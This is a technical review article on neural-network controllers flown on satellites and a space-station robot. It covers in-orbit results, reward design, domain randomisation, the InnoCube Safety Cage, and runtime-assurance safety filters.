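The five January runs come close to a controlled comparison because they all used the same network weights. The mean error fell from 580 pixels to 7.4 while the team changed only the software around the network. The Moon's phase doesn't explain the improvement, since the Moon was half lit on both 10 and 26 January. The network was also fast enough, as it needed about 0.09 seconds per image in ground tests on the same type of computer, and the pictures were half a second apart.

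The team changed several settings at once, so the comparison cannot show which repair mattered most. It is also unclear why the steering point ranged over 4,444 pixels horizontally but only 71 vertically on 9 January, since the published settings list a single gain and a single buffer for both directions. The Moon may have started almost level with the centre, or the satellite may respond differently when it turns about different axes.

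After the team repaired the loop, the network became the main limit on pointing accuracy. Lupu and colleagues attribute the small remaining swings to the network's imprecise outline of the Moon, which shifted the calculated centre from frame to frame. They expect better segmentation and further filter tuning to reduce the swings.

The tracking errors are based on the position the filter calculated, not the Moon's true position. If the network had mistaken another warm object for the Moon, the satellite could have pointed steadily at that object with an error of almost zero. Pictures from the run on 30 January show the Moon moving towards the centre, which is good evidence against such a mistake in that run. A stricter test would calculate the Moon's direction from the satellite's orbit and compare it with the measured attitude. The Moon is a convenient target because its direction can be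 calculated this way, but the same calculation could also have been used to point the satellite at the Moon without a network.

### Why the failures did no damage

The satellite had some protection because the experiment only chose a direction, and the ADCS decided how to drive the wheels to reach it. A wrong command therefore caused a controlled turn in the wrong direction, whereas a program that commands the wheels directly can set a satellite spinning. The satellite could also tolerate pointing the wrong way for a while, since it can communicate with the ground in any attitude.

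None of this detected the errors. The software kept sending commands based on points far outside the picture, and the team found the faults later in the recordings. A simple rule rejecting any target outside the picture would have stopped the most extreme commands on 9 January, but not the swings inside it. Another rule could have halted the run when the error grew over several pictures in a row.

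Such checks will matter more on the full Edge Node mission, in which small satellites are to fly in formation and approach each other. A satellite using its camera to manoeuvre could hit a neighbour 50 metres away if it lost track of it, whereas losing track of the Moon wastes only a few minutes of an experiment. nanosats.eu's *Edge Node Spacecraft* lists two satellites planned for launch at the end of 2027, and describes an onboard "autonomy watchdog" that is meant to keep the flight safe during experiments with learned software.

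### How much supervision is minimal?

Lupu and colleagues write that a spacecraft can learn in flight and act on what it has learned "with minimal human supervision". This fairly describes the tracking runs themselves. Nobody on the ground picked out the Moon or corrected the pointing during a run, and the loop worked without that help on 26 and 30 January.

The satellite needed people to get that far. They selected the 40 pictures, drew every label and arranged the training runs. After the failures, they studied the recordings, corrected the gain, then lowered it again, shortened the frame queue, changed the camera's and the filter's rates, and added and removed the smoothing. The first and last attempts were 66 days apart. Training on the satellite could change only how the network outlined the Moon, so even with more labels it could not have corrected the gain of 2 or made the other repairs.

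This limit is important for the distant missions that motivate the work, because a probe beyond the reach of quick help would need to detect that its pointing was getting worse and switch to a safer controller. The team tested neither ability. The probe would also need labels for any new object it had to follow. Lupu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on labelled data is restrictive, that labels are impractical to obtain in many space applications, and that onboard systems should ideally adapt without supervision from the ground.

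## Can a neural network trained in simulation steer a satellite safely?

On Edge Node Lite, the network only found the Moon, and a conventional controller decided how to drive the wheels. On InnoCube, the Würzburg team's LeLaR network set the torque of all three reaction wheels directly, so a series of bad outputs could have set the satellite spinning within seconds. Safety depended on how well training in simulation had prepared the network for the real satellite, and on the Safety Cage, which could switch the network off.

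### Trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies correct answers. The network issues commands in a simulator, a formula scores the result, and training makes high-scoring commands more likely. Djebko and colleagues gave their network 39 numbers each second:

| Input | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Attitude error as a quaternion, now and a second ago | 8 |
| Error in the turning rate, now and a second ago | 6 |
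| Wheel speeds, now and a second ago | 6 |
| Distance of the wheel speeds from their target speeds, now and a second ago | 6 |
| Magnetic field, now and a second ago | 6 |
| The last torque command | 3 |
| A combination of wheel speeds and magnetic field | 3 |
| Strength of the magnetic field | 1 |

Two successive states and the command between them show how the satellite is responding. The network outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, one for each wheel, and the software multiplies them by the maximum torque. The network has three hidden layers of 64 units and about 11,000 weights. The satellite's 40 MHz microcontroller computes an output in 38 milliseconds, which leaves most of each second free.

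The training method was a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The network steers the simulated satellite for a while with some randomness in its commands, and a second network predicts how much reward should follow from each state. Training then raises the probability of commands that lead to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of those that lead to less. PPO limits how far each update can shift these probabilities, because one large change based on a few lucky trials could ruin a working network.

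The reward depends on the angle θ between the current attitude and the target, through the error

e = 1 − cos(θ/2).

While the satellite is more than 1° from the target and getting closer, it earns exp(−e/0.14) per second, a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the error shrinks. If the error is growing, the reward is negative, between −0.9 and −2. Within 1° of the target, the version of the network that made most of the flights earned

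1 + 1/(ω + 0.1) + 1/(10⁵e + 0.1),

where ω is the turning rate. The formulas give these rewards, before any penalties:

| State of the satellite | Reward per second |
|---|---|
| 10° away, error growing ever faster | −1.0 |
| 60° away and closing | 0.4 |
| 10° away and closing | 1.0 |
| 0.9° away, at rest | 11.3 |
| 0.2° away, at rest | 15.0 |

The reward for resting just inside the 1° limit is more than ten times the reward for any approach, so the network gains most by getting there and stopping. Arriving early also helps, because training discounts future rewards by 5% per second, so a reward 20 seconds away counts for 36% of its value.

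### Why the simulation kept changing

A neural network usually works in situations that lie between its training examples and often fails outside them. If the simulated satellite's mass distribution and sensor errors had never varied, the network could have learned commands that suited only that satellite. The team therefore drew many of the simulator's settings at random, a method called domain randomisation.

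They varied the satellite's moments of inertia (how hard it is to turn about each axis) by up to 15%, although their final estimates differed from the original design figures by at most 2.5%. They also varied the orbit and the satellite's initial rotation, and added sensor noise based on vacuum-chamber tests and scaled up by a factor of 1.2.

InnoCube proved unexpectedly magnetic after launch, so the Earth's field kept twisting it. Its magnetorquers can cancel this effect by producing an opposing magnetic moment, but the satellite's moment along one axis was 0.46 A·m², and a single magnetorquer produces only about 0.35. The team had planned to run a second set too, but dropped the necessary software update for safety reasons. That left about 24% of the moment uncancelled, just within the simulation's random range for the cancellation error, which went up to 25%.

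Randomisation covers only what engineers think to vary. The real wheels sometimes fail to respond to commands for several seconds, and the simulation did not include this. The network handled it anyway, probably because it receives a new attitude error every second and can correct for what happened in the previous one. A conventional feedback controller has the same advantage.

### Retraining for tighter limits

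The original network had two parts, one for the wheels and one for the magnetorquers. The magnetorquer part was meant to keep the wheels away from low speeds, where their control is unreliable. It needed more than 2,000 seconds, much longer than a ground pass, so the team used only the wheel part in flight. At four bytes per weight, the two parts together would fill 105 kB, the size of the uploaded file, so the magnetorquer part was probably uploaded too but switched off.

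After installing the software on the satellite but before the first test, the team tightened the limits:

| Limit | Original training | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed about the two short axes | 16,400 rpm | 1,000 rpm, later 1,500 |
| Wheel speed about the long axis | 16,400 rpm | 500 rpm, later 700 |
| Wheel acceleration | 336 rpm per second | 50 rpm per second, later 100 |
| Turning rate of the satellite, per axis | No limit | 20° per second |

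The software enforced the wheel limits by clipping, so if the network requested too much torque, the wheel received the maximum allowed and the manoeuvre took longer. But if the satellite turned faster than 20° per second, the controller switched off. The original training included no incentive to stay below that rate, so the network might have lost control halfway through a large turn. The team still flew it once, successfully, before training it further.

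The further training began from the existing weights, since the network could already turn a satellite. The simulator now included the flight limits, and the reward had new penalties. One applied to turning faster than 10° per second about any axis, half the shutdown rate, and grew with the square of the excess. Another applied to sudden changes in the commands and was 50 times the square of the change in output. Changing one wheel's command from 0.3 to −0.3 subtracted 18 points, which was more than the network could gain from a second of nearly perfect pointing. Without this penalty, the network might have avoided the rate penalty by switching rapidly between strong commands in opposite directions, which would be reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designers did not intend).

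This training ran for a billion simulated seconds, about 32 years of flight, in 100-second episodes. It made fast turns unlikely, but a penalty during training cannot stop a network from exceeding a limit in flight, so the Safety Cage had to enforce the limit.

### How the Safety Cage works

The design follows a machine-learning handbook from the European body that sets standards for space engineering. The team began with a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which lists the ways a system can fail, what each failure would cause and how serious it would be. They identified three main dangers. A faulty controller could use the wheels to spin the satellite at more than 20° per second. Outside disturbances could gradually load the wheels with angular momentum, which would pass into the satellite's body if someone switched the wheels off. Wrong magnetorquer commands could also spin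 the satellite up if they were applied for long enough.

The cage consists of hard limits and a monitor that enforces them. The most important limits apply to wheel speed and wheel torque. If a wheel and the satellite both start at rest, the satellite's rate is

turning rate = wheel speed × wheel inertia / satellite inertia.

The published inertias give the fastest spin that one wheel could cause about each kind of axis:

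| Setting | Short axes | Long axis |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel at its full rated momentum | 40° per second | 175° per second |
| Limits in the first test | 8° per second | 17° per second |
| Later limits | 12° per second | 24° per second |

In the first test, the wheel limits alone would have kept the satellite below 20° per second. After the team relaxed those limits, the long-axis wheel could turn the satellite faster than that, so protection depended on the monitor.

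The torque limit gives the monitor more time to act. At 100 rpm per second, the long-axis wheel adds about 3.5° per second to the satellite's spin every second, so the satellite takes about six seconds to reach 20° per second. At the torque used in the original training, it would have taken less than two. A monitor that checks once a second, like the rest of the attitude system, might first detect the satellite spinning at 23° per second with the limit, and at more than 30° per second with the original torque.

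The monitor runs in parallel with the control loop. It receives all the attitude system's telemetry, including raw sensor readings, and compares it with limits that operators can change by command. Because it checks measurements rather than the network's internal computations, it responds the same way to a bad network, a software bug or an operator's mistake. If a value exceeds its limit, the attitude system disables the active controller, enters an idle state and stops sending commands to the wheels and magnetorquers. It turns the wheels off after a set period. If the wheels caused the satellite to spin, most of the spin disappears as they slow down, because they return the momentum they took from the satellite's body.

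The network then stays off, even if the readings return to normal, until an operator resets and reconfigures the system for another experiment. Experiments were also limited to 15 minutes, which protected the battery too.

An uploaded network also stays inactive until an operator sends a separate command to load it. The file goes into the attitude system's flash memory, which can hold several versions. A corrupted or mistaken upload is therefore harmless until someone loads it.

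### Why idling is safe on InnoCube

An idle satellite drifts and may tumble. InnoCube can tolerate this because it has solar panels on all its long sides and, even while tumbling, collects more power than it uses. OPS-SAT's safe mode also needed no pointing. If the cage switched the network off unnecessarily, the team would lose only an experiment of a few minutes.

A satellite with panels on one side could drain its battery in the same state. Sunlight might enter a telescope's optics, and a craft approaching another could drift into it. Djebko and colleagues mention deep-space probes as a use for learned controllers, but a probe that stopped controlling its attitude could turn its antenna away from Earth and never receive the command to reset. Such missions would need a trusted controller to take over, or a mathematical safety filter that corrects dangerous commands without switching the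 learned controller off.

The cage does not protect against every failure. It limits motion, so it cannot detect a satellite that turns slowly and smoothly towards the wrong target. It is a separate software module, not a separate computer, so it would probably stop if the attitude computer crashed. It also measures the turning rate with the same gyroscope that the network uses. If that gyroscope stuck at zero, the cage would detect no rotation, however fast the satellite was spinning. The wheel limits would still work, because wheel speed comes from a different measurement.

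No experiment triggered the cage, which is a good sign for the network but means that the shutdown has never had to stop a failing controller in orbit. The team published results for 16 manoeuvres. If these were independent, 16 manoeuvres without a trigger would still be compatible with a trigger rate of about one in six. The operators could easily test the shutdown by lowering the rate limit to, for example, 3° per second and commanding an ordinary turn.

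### The flights

In the first manoeuvre, on 30 October 2025, the network had to turn the satellite by about 149° while the satellite was in contact with the ground. The team counts a manoeuvre as settled when all three angles stay within 1° of the target for at least 15 seconds. The angles reached that range after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording.

Once the satellite could execute command lists without supervision, the team repeated one manoeuvre several times. On 17 December the retrained network completed seven turns at two-minute intervals. The first started from an arbitrary attitude about 27° from the target, and the other six were turns of 120°. InnoCube's existing controller had received the same commands two days earlier. The table gives the settling times in seconds, with a dash where the satellite did not settle within 1°.

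| Turn | Network in orbit | Network in simulation | Existing controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 14 | – |
| 2 | 92 | 38 | – |
| 3 | 66 | 38 | 66 |
| 4 | 44 | 36 | – |
| 5 | 96 | 38 | 72 |
| 6 | 74 | 38 | 74 |
| 7 | 44 | 36 | – |

The network settled the satellite every time, but the six large turns took an average of 69 seconds in orbit, compared with 37 in simulation. Their times also varied much more. In simulation they differed by two seconds, while in orbit one turn took more than twice as long as another that began from the same attitude. The unreliable wheels probably caused much of this difference between simulator and satellite, known as the sim-to-real gap. Final accuracy hardly suffered, since no angle left the 1° band after settling.

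In another experiment on 15 December, the network made six turns from different starting attitudes and settled in 52 to 124 seconds. The existing controller settled in two of the six. Over both series, the network succeeded in all 13 turns and the existing controller in five.

### A rival that nobody had tuned for this

InnoCube's existing controller is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a standard design. It applies one torque proportional to the attitude error, which turns the satellite towards the target, and another proportional to the turning rate, which slows it down. The team had tuned it by hand in simulation, long before the comparison, for tasks that needed an accuracy of only 17° or 90°. They present it as a reference for the satellite's normal behaviour, not as a fair comparison.

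The published settings suggest a simple reason why it missed the 1° mark. For a small error θ in radians, the torque about the long axis is about

torque = 0.2 × 0.00399 × θ/2 newton metres.

The torque is multiplied by 0.2 about the long axis because the satellite is easier to turn about that axis. An error of 1° is 0.0175 radians, so the controller commands about 7 millionths of a newton metre. But in the team's simulation, the smallest torque a wheel could produce was 15 millionths. If the real wheels also do not respond to smaller commands, the PD controller could not correct an error below roughly 2° about the long axis once the satellite had stopped turning. About the other two axes, where the torque is five times as strong for the same error, the limit is roughly 0.4°.

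The flight data fit this explanation well. In the repeated turns, the PD controller's average errors after settling were at most roughly 0.5° around the short axes but reached 1.6° around the long one. It would have settled in all seven of these turns with a threshold of 1.8° instead of 1°, and in all six varied turns with a threshold of 2°.

A larger gain for the long axis might therefore have removed most of the difference. The team could check this with another 15-minute experiment, though too large a gain can cause oscillation in a system that acts only once a second. When the existing controller did settle in the repeated turns, it took 66 to 74 seconds, about as long as the network on average, and its commands were smoother than the network's. The results show that a learned controller can do this job, but they give little reason to think it does so better than a well-tuned conventional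 one.

This also weakens the practical case for the method. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) presents faster development as the main advantage, since engineers can spend months or years tuning a conventional controller by hand. But LeLaR needed a detailed simulator, a carefully designed reward and a second round of training when the limits changed, and neither the announcement nor the paper compares the working hours for the two approaches. The case for learning would be stronger for a spacecraft whose behaviour is hard to describe with simple equations, such as one with large flexible panels or sloshing fuel.

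### One degree according to a gyroscope

All these accuracy figures come from the gyroscope alone. It measures how fast the satellite turns, and the software adds up the measurements to compute how far it has turned. InnoCube has no star tracker, and its Sun sensors and magnetometer together were not accurate enough to provide a continuous attitude.

For this reason the team tested only relative turns. Before each repeated manoeuvre, the operators used a command list to define the satellite's current attitude as 120° from the target, wherever it was actually pointing, and the network then turned it by that amount. This is a sensible way to test control separately from measurement, and it let the team repeat a turn without first moving the satellite back.

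The gyroscope data cannot show where the satellite really pointed. Suppose the gyroscope reads 0.01° per second too high. After 100 seconds, the computed angle is wrong by 1°. The network holds this computed angle at zero, so the satellite drifts away from its target while the telemetry shows perfect pointing. Djebko and colleagues call their figures a conservative estimate because the measurements contain noise and some remaining bias. This is reasonable for random noise, which makes the satellite look less steady than it is, but a constant bias makes the pointing look more accurate than it is, because the controller and the evaluation use the same gyroscope data. An independent sensor would show where the satellite really pointed. Until then, "within 1°" describes how well the network followed its gyroscope, which is the part of the task it was trained for.

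The flights do not support the university's broad claim that AI "can be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions". The satellite's survival never depended on the network's pointing, and the safety features worked partly because InnoCube could do without pointing. The experiments left the satellite unharmed. The University of Würzburg's *One year in space* (2026) reports that it was still fully functional in January 2026, with more tests of the network planned until June. The team wants the network to control the magnetorquers as well, which would require much longer experiments.

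### HOPAS and the slow data link

Three years earlier, Airbus had tried a more ambitious controller on OPS-SAT, the Hybrid Online Policy Adaptation Strategy (HOPAS), which was meant to keep learning in orbit. The idea came from a problem on the Solar Orbiter spacecraft in 2020, when unstable friction in the reaction wheels disturbed its pointing. Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan and colleagues (2023) report in *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware* that, in a simulation of this disturbance, HOPAS reduced the pointing error to almost a tenth of the error that remained after engineers retuned the controller by hand.

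HOPAS adds a correction from a neural network to the torque from a conventional controller. An untrained network produces random commands, so the conventional controller has to keep the satellite stable while the network learns. The network needed about a day to learn, but experiments on OPS-SAT could last at most four hours, so the team made the program save its state and resume later. In one simulation, this increased the total learning time from 146 to 198 hours.

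The main obstacle was the connection between the experimental processor and the attitude system. HOPAS needed fresh attitude data twice a second. In a three-hour test in orbit, 17% of the requests took more than two seconds, the slowest took over 13, and the connection failed completely for the last hour. A controller that keeps acting on old data can build up a large wrong command, as happened with delayed pictures on Edge Node Lite. The team therefore set the torque to zero whenever no new data had arrived. In simulation, this greatly reduced the disturbances after each gap.

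In November 2022 the team ran an open-loop test, sending the satellite a fixed sequence of wheel commands without any feedback from its attitude. The test revealed a reversed sign in their software that, with feedback running, would have made the controller push the satellite away from its target. The satellite also drifted in ways the team could not explain. They had already lost the summer to file-system trouble on the experimental processor. When they wrote their account, neither closed-loop control nor the learning algorithm had run in orbit, and the full closed loop never did.

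The Airbus team concluded that they should have tested the data link before refining the algorithm, as the OPS-SAT operators had advised. LeLaR avoided the problem because its network ran on the attitude system's own microcontroller. This was a much smaller computer, which could run a frozen network but would have left little room for learning on board.

### A fallback that had to act

On 27 May 2025, before LeLaR flew, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to fly an Astrobee robot inside the International Space Station. Astrobee is a cube about 30 cm wide that moves through the station's air with electric fans. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* and believe it was the first time a free-flying robot in space had been controlled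 using reinforcement learning.

The network received the robot's speeds and its errors in position and orientation, and returned a force and a torque, so it controlled the robot's position as well as its orientation. As in Würzburg, the team trained it with PPO in randomized simulations. They varied the target position and, in some experiments, the robot's mass. They then tried the network in NASA's simulator and on a robot floating on a cushion of air over a granite table.

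The flight test lasted about seven minutes and consisted of eight manoeuvres. The robot undocked, turned 20° in each direction, moved half a metre and returned towards its dock. The first docking attempt failed. When the position error exceeded a preset threshold, the software switched from the network to Astrobee's normal controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, and the network docked the robot while the communication link was down.

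The data are not enough to determine why the first attempt failed. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot's position estimate was wrong because the station itself had moved. The normal controller, which serves as the fallback, uses the same position estimates, so a lasting error in them could have affected it too. The network was also less accurate than the normal controller in most of the ground comparisons, and the undocking data from the station showed the same pattern when compared with an ideal simulation of that controller.

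Astrobee could not go idle as InnoCube would have done, because a robot drifting through a crewed station may hit something. It needed a second controller that could stop it and hold its position, and the failed docking was a real test of this fallback. That event is better evidence for the fallback than InnoCube's 16 uneventful manoeuvres are for the Safety Cage, although the fallback did not have to handle a satellite spinning out of control.

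The Astrobee test does not contradict the Würzburg team's claim to be first, because the claim concerns the attitude of a spacecraft in orbit and Astrobee flew inside one. InnoCube may no longer be the only example. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Военные США впервые передали управление спутником искусственному интеллекту прямо на орбите*, an August 2026 article on the Russian news site iXBT, that the US military had let a neural network control a satellite's attitude in orbit.

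## How can a safety filter overrule a learned controller?

InnoCube's Safety Cage switches a controller off only after a measurement has broken a limit. Runtime assurance acts earlier. Its software sits between the controller and the actuators, checks each command before it takes effect, and replaces or changes any that would lead to danger. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) calls safe mode a rudimentary form of runtime assurance. The check uses only the command and the satellite's state, so the same filter works for a neural network, a conventional controller or a person with a joystick.

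The filter can switch to a backup controller or change the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues call both methods "runtime assurance", but *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for switching.

### Switching to a trusted backup

For the switching design, engineers supply a second controller that is simpler than the learned one and easier to trust. At each step,

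applied command = requested command, if the state it leads to is safe

applied command = backup command, otherwise.

A state is safe only if the actuators can keep the craft within its limits from then on. A craft one metre from a collision and closing fast has not hit anything yet, but its state is unsafe because it can no longer stop in time.

Engineers can describe these states in advance with a formula, or the software can test for them during operation by simulating the backup controller. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) used the second method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. The filter predicted the effect of the requested command, then simulated up to 100 steps under the backup controller. It rejected the command if the pendulum leaned too far in any of those steps.

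Switching to the backup controller interrupts the task. The backup is usually less efficient, and control may pass back and forth between the two controllers near a safety limit.

### Changing a command as little as possible

The other kind of filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖requested command − applied command‖²

subject to every safety constraint and to the limits of the actuators.

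For three wheels, the squared difference is the sum of the wheels' squared differences. If the requested command already meets all the constraints, the smallest possible change is zero, so the filter passes the command through unchanged.

The safety constraints usually come from control barrier functions. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the satellite's state x that is positive within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The state changes according to

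dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f describes the motion without any command and g describes the effect of the command u. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the actuators can deliver at least one command for which

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice for α(h) is a constant times h. The safety margin h may shrink, but the maximum rate falls as h gets smaller and reaches zero at the limit. In theory, a satellite that starts within the limit therefore stays within it.

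Take a satellite that turns about one axis at a rate ω and must stay below 20 degrees per second. The margin is h = 20 − ω. If the satellite's angular acceleration is a, then dh/dt = −a. With α(h) = 0.5h, where the coefficient is 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

−a + 0.5 × (20 − ω) ≥ 0, or a ≤ 0.5 × (20 − ω).

At 18 degrees per second, the acceleration may be at most 1 degree per second squared. If the network requests 3, the filter looks for the value of a that minimises (3 − a)² without exceeding 1, and the answer is 1. The same request has different results at other rates:

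| Present rate (°/s) | Highest acceleration allowed (°/s²) | Applied when the network requests 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 14 | 3 | 3 |
| 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row, a disturbance has pushed the satellite past the limit, and the filter slows it down. If the satellite is turning at 18 and the network keeps requesting 3, the rate rises to 18.8 after one second and 19.3 after two, and approaches 20 without reaching it. Without the filter, the rate would pass 20 after 0.7 seconds, and a monitor like the Safety Cage would end the manoeuvre. A second constraint, with h = 20 + ω, limits the rate in the other direction.

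With a larger coefficient, the filter doesn't intervene until the satellite is closer to the limit, but it can act only when the software runs. Suppose the software runs once a second, as on InnoCube, and the coefficient is 1.5. At 18 degrees per second, the filter would allow the full acceleration of 3 degrees per second squared, and by the next check the satellite would be turning at 21 degrees per second, which is above the limit. To prevent this in the example, the coefficient times the interval between checks must not exceed 1.

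Limits on position or direction need more work. *Fuel-Efficient Control Barrier Function-Embedded Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2026) defines the relative degree of h as the number of times one must differentiate it before the command appears. For the turning rate, this number is one. For the angle between a telescope and the Sun it is two, because a torque changes the rate and the rate then changes the angle. The simple condition would not contain the command at all, so it could not restrict it. One remedy is to build the stopping distance into h. In the tests described below, the constraint against collisions has this form:

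closing speed ≤ √(2 × 0.078 × (distance − 10)).

The distance is measured in metres between the centres of two craft, each with a radius of 5 metres. The filter assumes braking of 0.078 metres per second squared. A craft closing at 1 metre per second needs 6.4 metres to stop, so the centres must be at least 16.4 metres apart.

### The STARS programme

Teams in Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), a three-year programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, developed learned controllers and filters for satellites that inspect or dock with other satellites. Such manoeuvres can go badly wrong even without learning, as in 2005, when DART, a test of autonomous rendezvous, collided with its target after a series of faults.

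The main STARS task is inspection, in which one craft flies around another until it has seen 99 points on the other's surface. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues trained networks for this task with PPO, the method also used for LeLaR. Each network has two hidden layers of 256 units and outputs a thrust along each of three axes. Some networks received only position and velocity, while others also received the Sun's direction, the number of points seen so far and the direction of the nearest unseen group. The reward rose with the number of points inspected and fell with fuel use. It had no term for safety, and the filter was off during training, so safety depended on applying the filter afterwards.

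Hobbs and colleagues count 14 constraints that the complete filter enforces together, and list 11 kinds. The motion constraints include avoiding collisions, slowing down near the other craft, and staying on a path that would miss it if the thrusters failed. The attitude and resource constraints keep sensors pointed away from the Sun, keep the antenna in contact with the ground, and maintain charge and temperature. The optimising filter enforces most of these constraints. A limit on total fuel does not fit a barrier function, so a switching filter enforces it.

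The programme also tried to prove a network safe without a filter. A STARS team and researchers at Stanford proved that a network for docking in two dimensions would always dock and never crash from any starting point in a bounded region. Hobbs and colleagues note that current methods of this kind work only for networks with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics, so harder tasks still need the filter.

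### Drones in place of spacecraft

Dunlap and colleagues tested the inspection networks and the filter in a laboratory, where a computer calculated the spacecraft's orbital motion and a quadrotor drone flying in a cage reproduced it on a smaller scale. The filter enforced six constraints at once: no collision, a maximum distance of 1,000 metres, a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches, and a limit of 1 metre per second along each of the three axes. The constraints support one another. For example, the speed limit ten metres from the other craft's centre is 0.22 metres per second. The craft can stop from that speed in about 30 centimetres, so the collision constraint rarely requires much further correction.

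In six runs, the controllers used only simulated positions, and the drone just displayed the result. The team then repeated three of these runs with the drone's measured position fed back into the software. The spacecraft filter was active in two of the three, so there is little evidence about how it handles real measurements.

In one of those two runs, the team deliberately tried to cause a collision by replacing the network with a conventional controller that steered straight for the other craft's centre. The filter held the simulated craft at 10 metres when it used simulated positions, but when it used measured positions, the craft crossed that boundary and then stayed near it, because the barrier condition requires a retreat whenever h is negative. The filter stopped the craft from continuing towards the centre, but the two craft would touch at 10 metres, so in orbit this would have been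 a collision. This run does not fit Hobbs and colleagues' summary of the laboratory tests, which says that the controller stayed on task "while adhering to safety constraints".

The laboratory's scale made the test demanding, because an error of 1.5 centimetres in the cage counted as a metre in space. A boundary a few metres further out might have allowed for the errors, but it would also have kept the inspector further away.

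When a network controlled the craft using simulated positions, the filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits. The craft flew a tighter path and missed some of the points, but its total thrust use fell by 10 metres per second. With measured positions, the craft drifted towards the laboratory wall until a separate filter, designed to protect the drones, pushed it back. The spacecraft filter did not stop the drift because it enforces only the constraints written into it, and none covered the wall.

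In another STARS laboratory test, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person steered a rotating platform with a joystick while a filter kept a laser on the platform from pointing into a forbidden cone. Hobbs and colleagues report no tests in orbit.

### Is the filter fast enough?

A filter has to find its answer before the next command is due. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, estimate that inspection needs no more than ten commands a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. They ran three versions of the optimising filter on a radiation-tolerant processor and on three commercial boards. These are the times for the filter alone, in milliseconds:

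| Filter | Radiation-tolerant: typical | Longest | Commercial: typical | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe states defined in advance | 0.12 | 0.42 | 3–7 | 148 |
| Safe states found by simulating a backup | 0.5–6 | 9 | 6–35 | 543 |
| Version for widely spaced commands | 4–15 | 60,000 | 14–36 | 579 |

The longest computation times matter most because the satellite may keep carrying out an old command while it waits. The 60,000 milliseconds figure is the one-minute limit at which the program stopped searching for an answer. Its constraints were nonlinear, so it needed a slower and less reliable kind of solver.

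The first version easily met the requirement on the radiation-tolerant processor. On a commercial board, it took more than 100 milliseconds in at least one of 1,000 trials. Hobbs and colleagues write that most versions stayed "well below 2 milliseconds" on both types of hardware, but the measurements for the commercial boards contradict this. The team also used C++ on the radiation-tolerant processor and Python, which is usually slower, on the commercial boards, so the comparison is little evidence of how the hardware differs.

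The processors tested were all larger than InnoCube's 40 MHz microcontroller, and none was fully hardened against radiation. A filter for the turning rate alone would still be practical on a very small satellite, because the worked example needs only one multiplication and one comparison.

### Learning to lean on the filter

A filter can also run during training, so that the network never experiences a crash. Hamilton and colleagues tested what this does to the result by training 880 networks, all in simulation, on a pendulum and on docking in two and three dimensions. They tried several filters and two learning algorithms, and repeated each arrangement with ten random starting points. Afterwards they tested the networks with the filter on and with it removed. These are the success rates for docking with PPO and a switching filter that simulated its backup:

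| Task | Training | Filter on | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No penalty when the filter stepped in | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Penalty when the filter stepped in | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No penalty when the filter stepped in | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Penalty when the filter stepped in | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, many networks came to depend on the filter. If the backup always slows the spacecraft when it approaches too fast, training gives the network no incentive to learn to brake. Penalizing each intervention adds that incentive, but in two dimensions it only reduced the dependence. Results also varied widely between random starting points.

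The most consistent method overall was to train without a filter and penalise the network for breaking the limits. This is sensible in simulation, where a crash does no damage. But a network that learned while steering a real satellite, as Airbus intended with HOPAS, would need protection from its first command.

By contrast, *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that removing both the filter and its penalty made controllers for a simulated pendulum, cart and quadrotor worse. Because the experiment removed both together, it cannot show which of them had helped. Either way, a team that trains a network with a filter should test it without one before assuming that the network would still work if the filter failed.

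### Which methods give a guarantee?

Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on reinforcement learning for spacecraft and compared five ways of handling constraints:

| Method | When it acts | What it can assure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Training | Nothing about any single flight | The network may accept a penalty to gain more reward |
| Budget for violations | Training | A limit on the average violation | A single flight can exceed the budget |
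| Action mask | When the network chooses from a list | It never chooses a forbidden entry | It covers only listed actions, and needs a default if all are forbidden |
| Barrier-function filter | Every command | The satellite stays within the limits, under stated assumptions | The model, measurements and timing must be good enough |
| Switch to a backup | Every command | The backup takes over in time, under stated assumptions | The monitor, the backup and the moment of switching must all be safe |

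Penalties, such as those LeLaR's team added for fast turns, don't guarantee that a learned controller will avoid the penalized behavior. A budget limits only the average violation across flights. If the budget is one second of excessive spin per flight, a network that stays within the spin limit on 99 flights and exceeds it for 100 seconds on the next still meets the budget, though that one failure may end the satellite's mission.

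A mask gives a firm but narrow guarantee. It suits a choice such as "take a picture" or "charge the battery" better than a continuous wheel torque. Only the two methods that check every command can guarantee that a continuously controlled satellite will stay within its limits on each flight, and only under certain conditions. The methods also work well together, because a penalty can make dangerous commands rare and a filter can catch those that remain.

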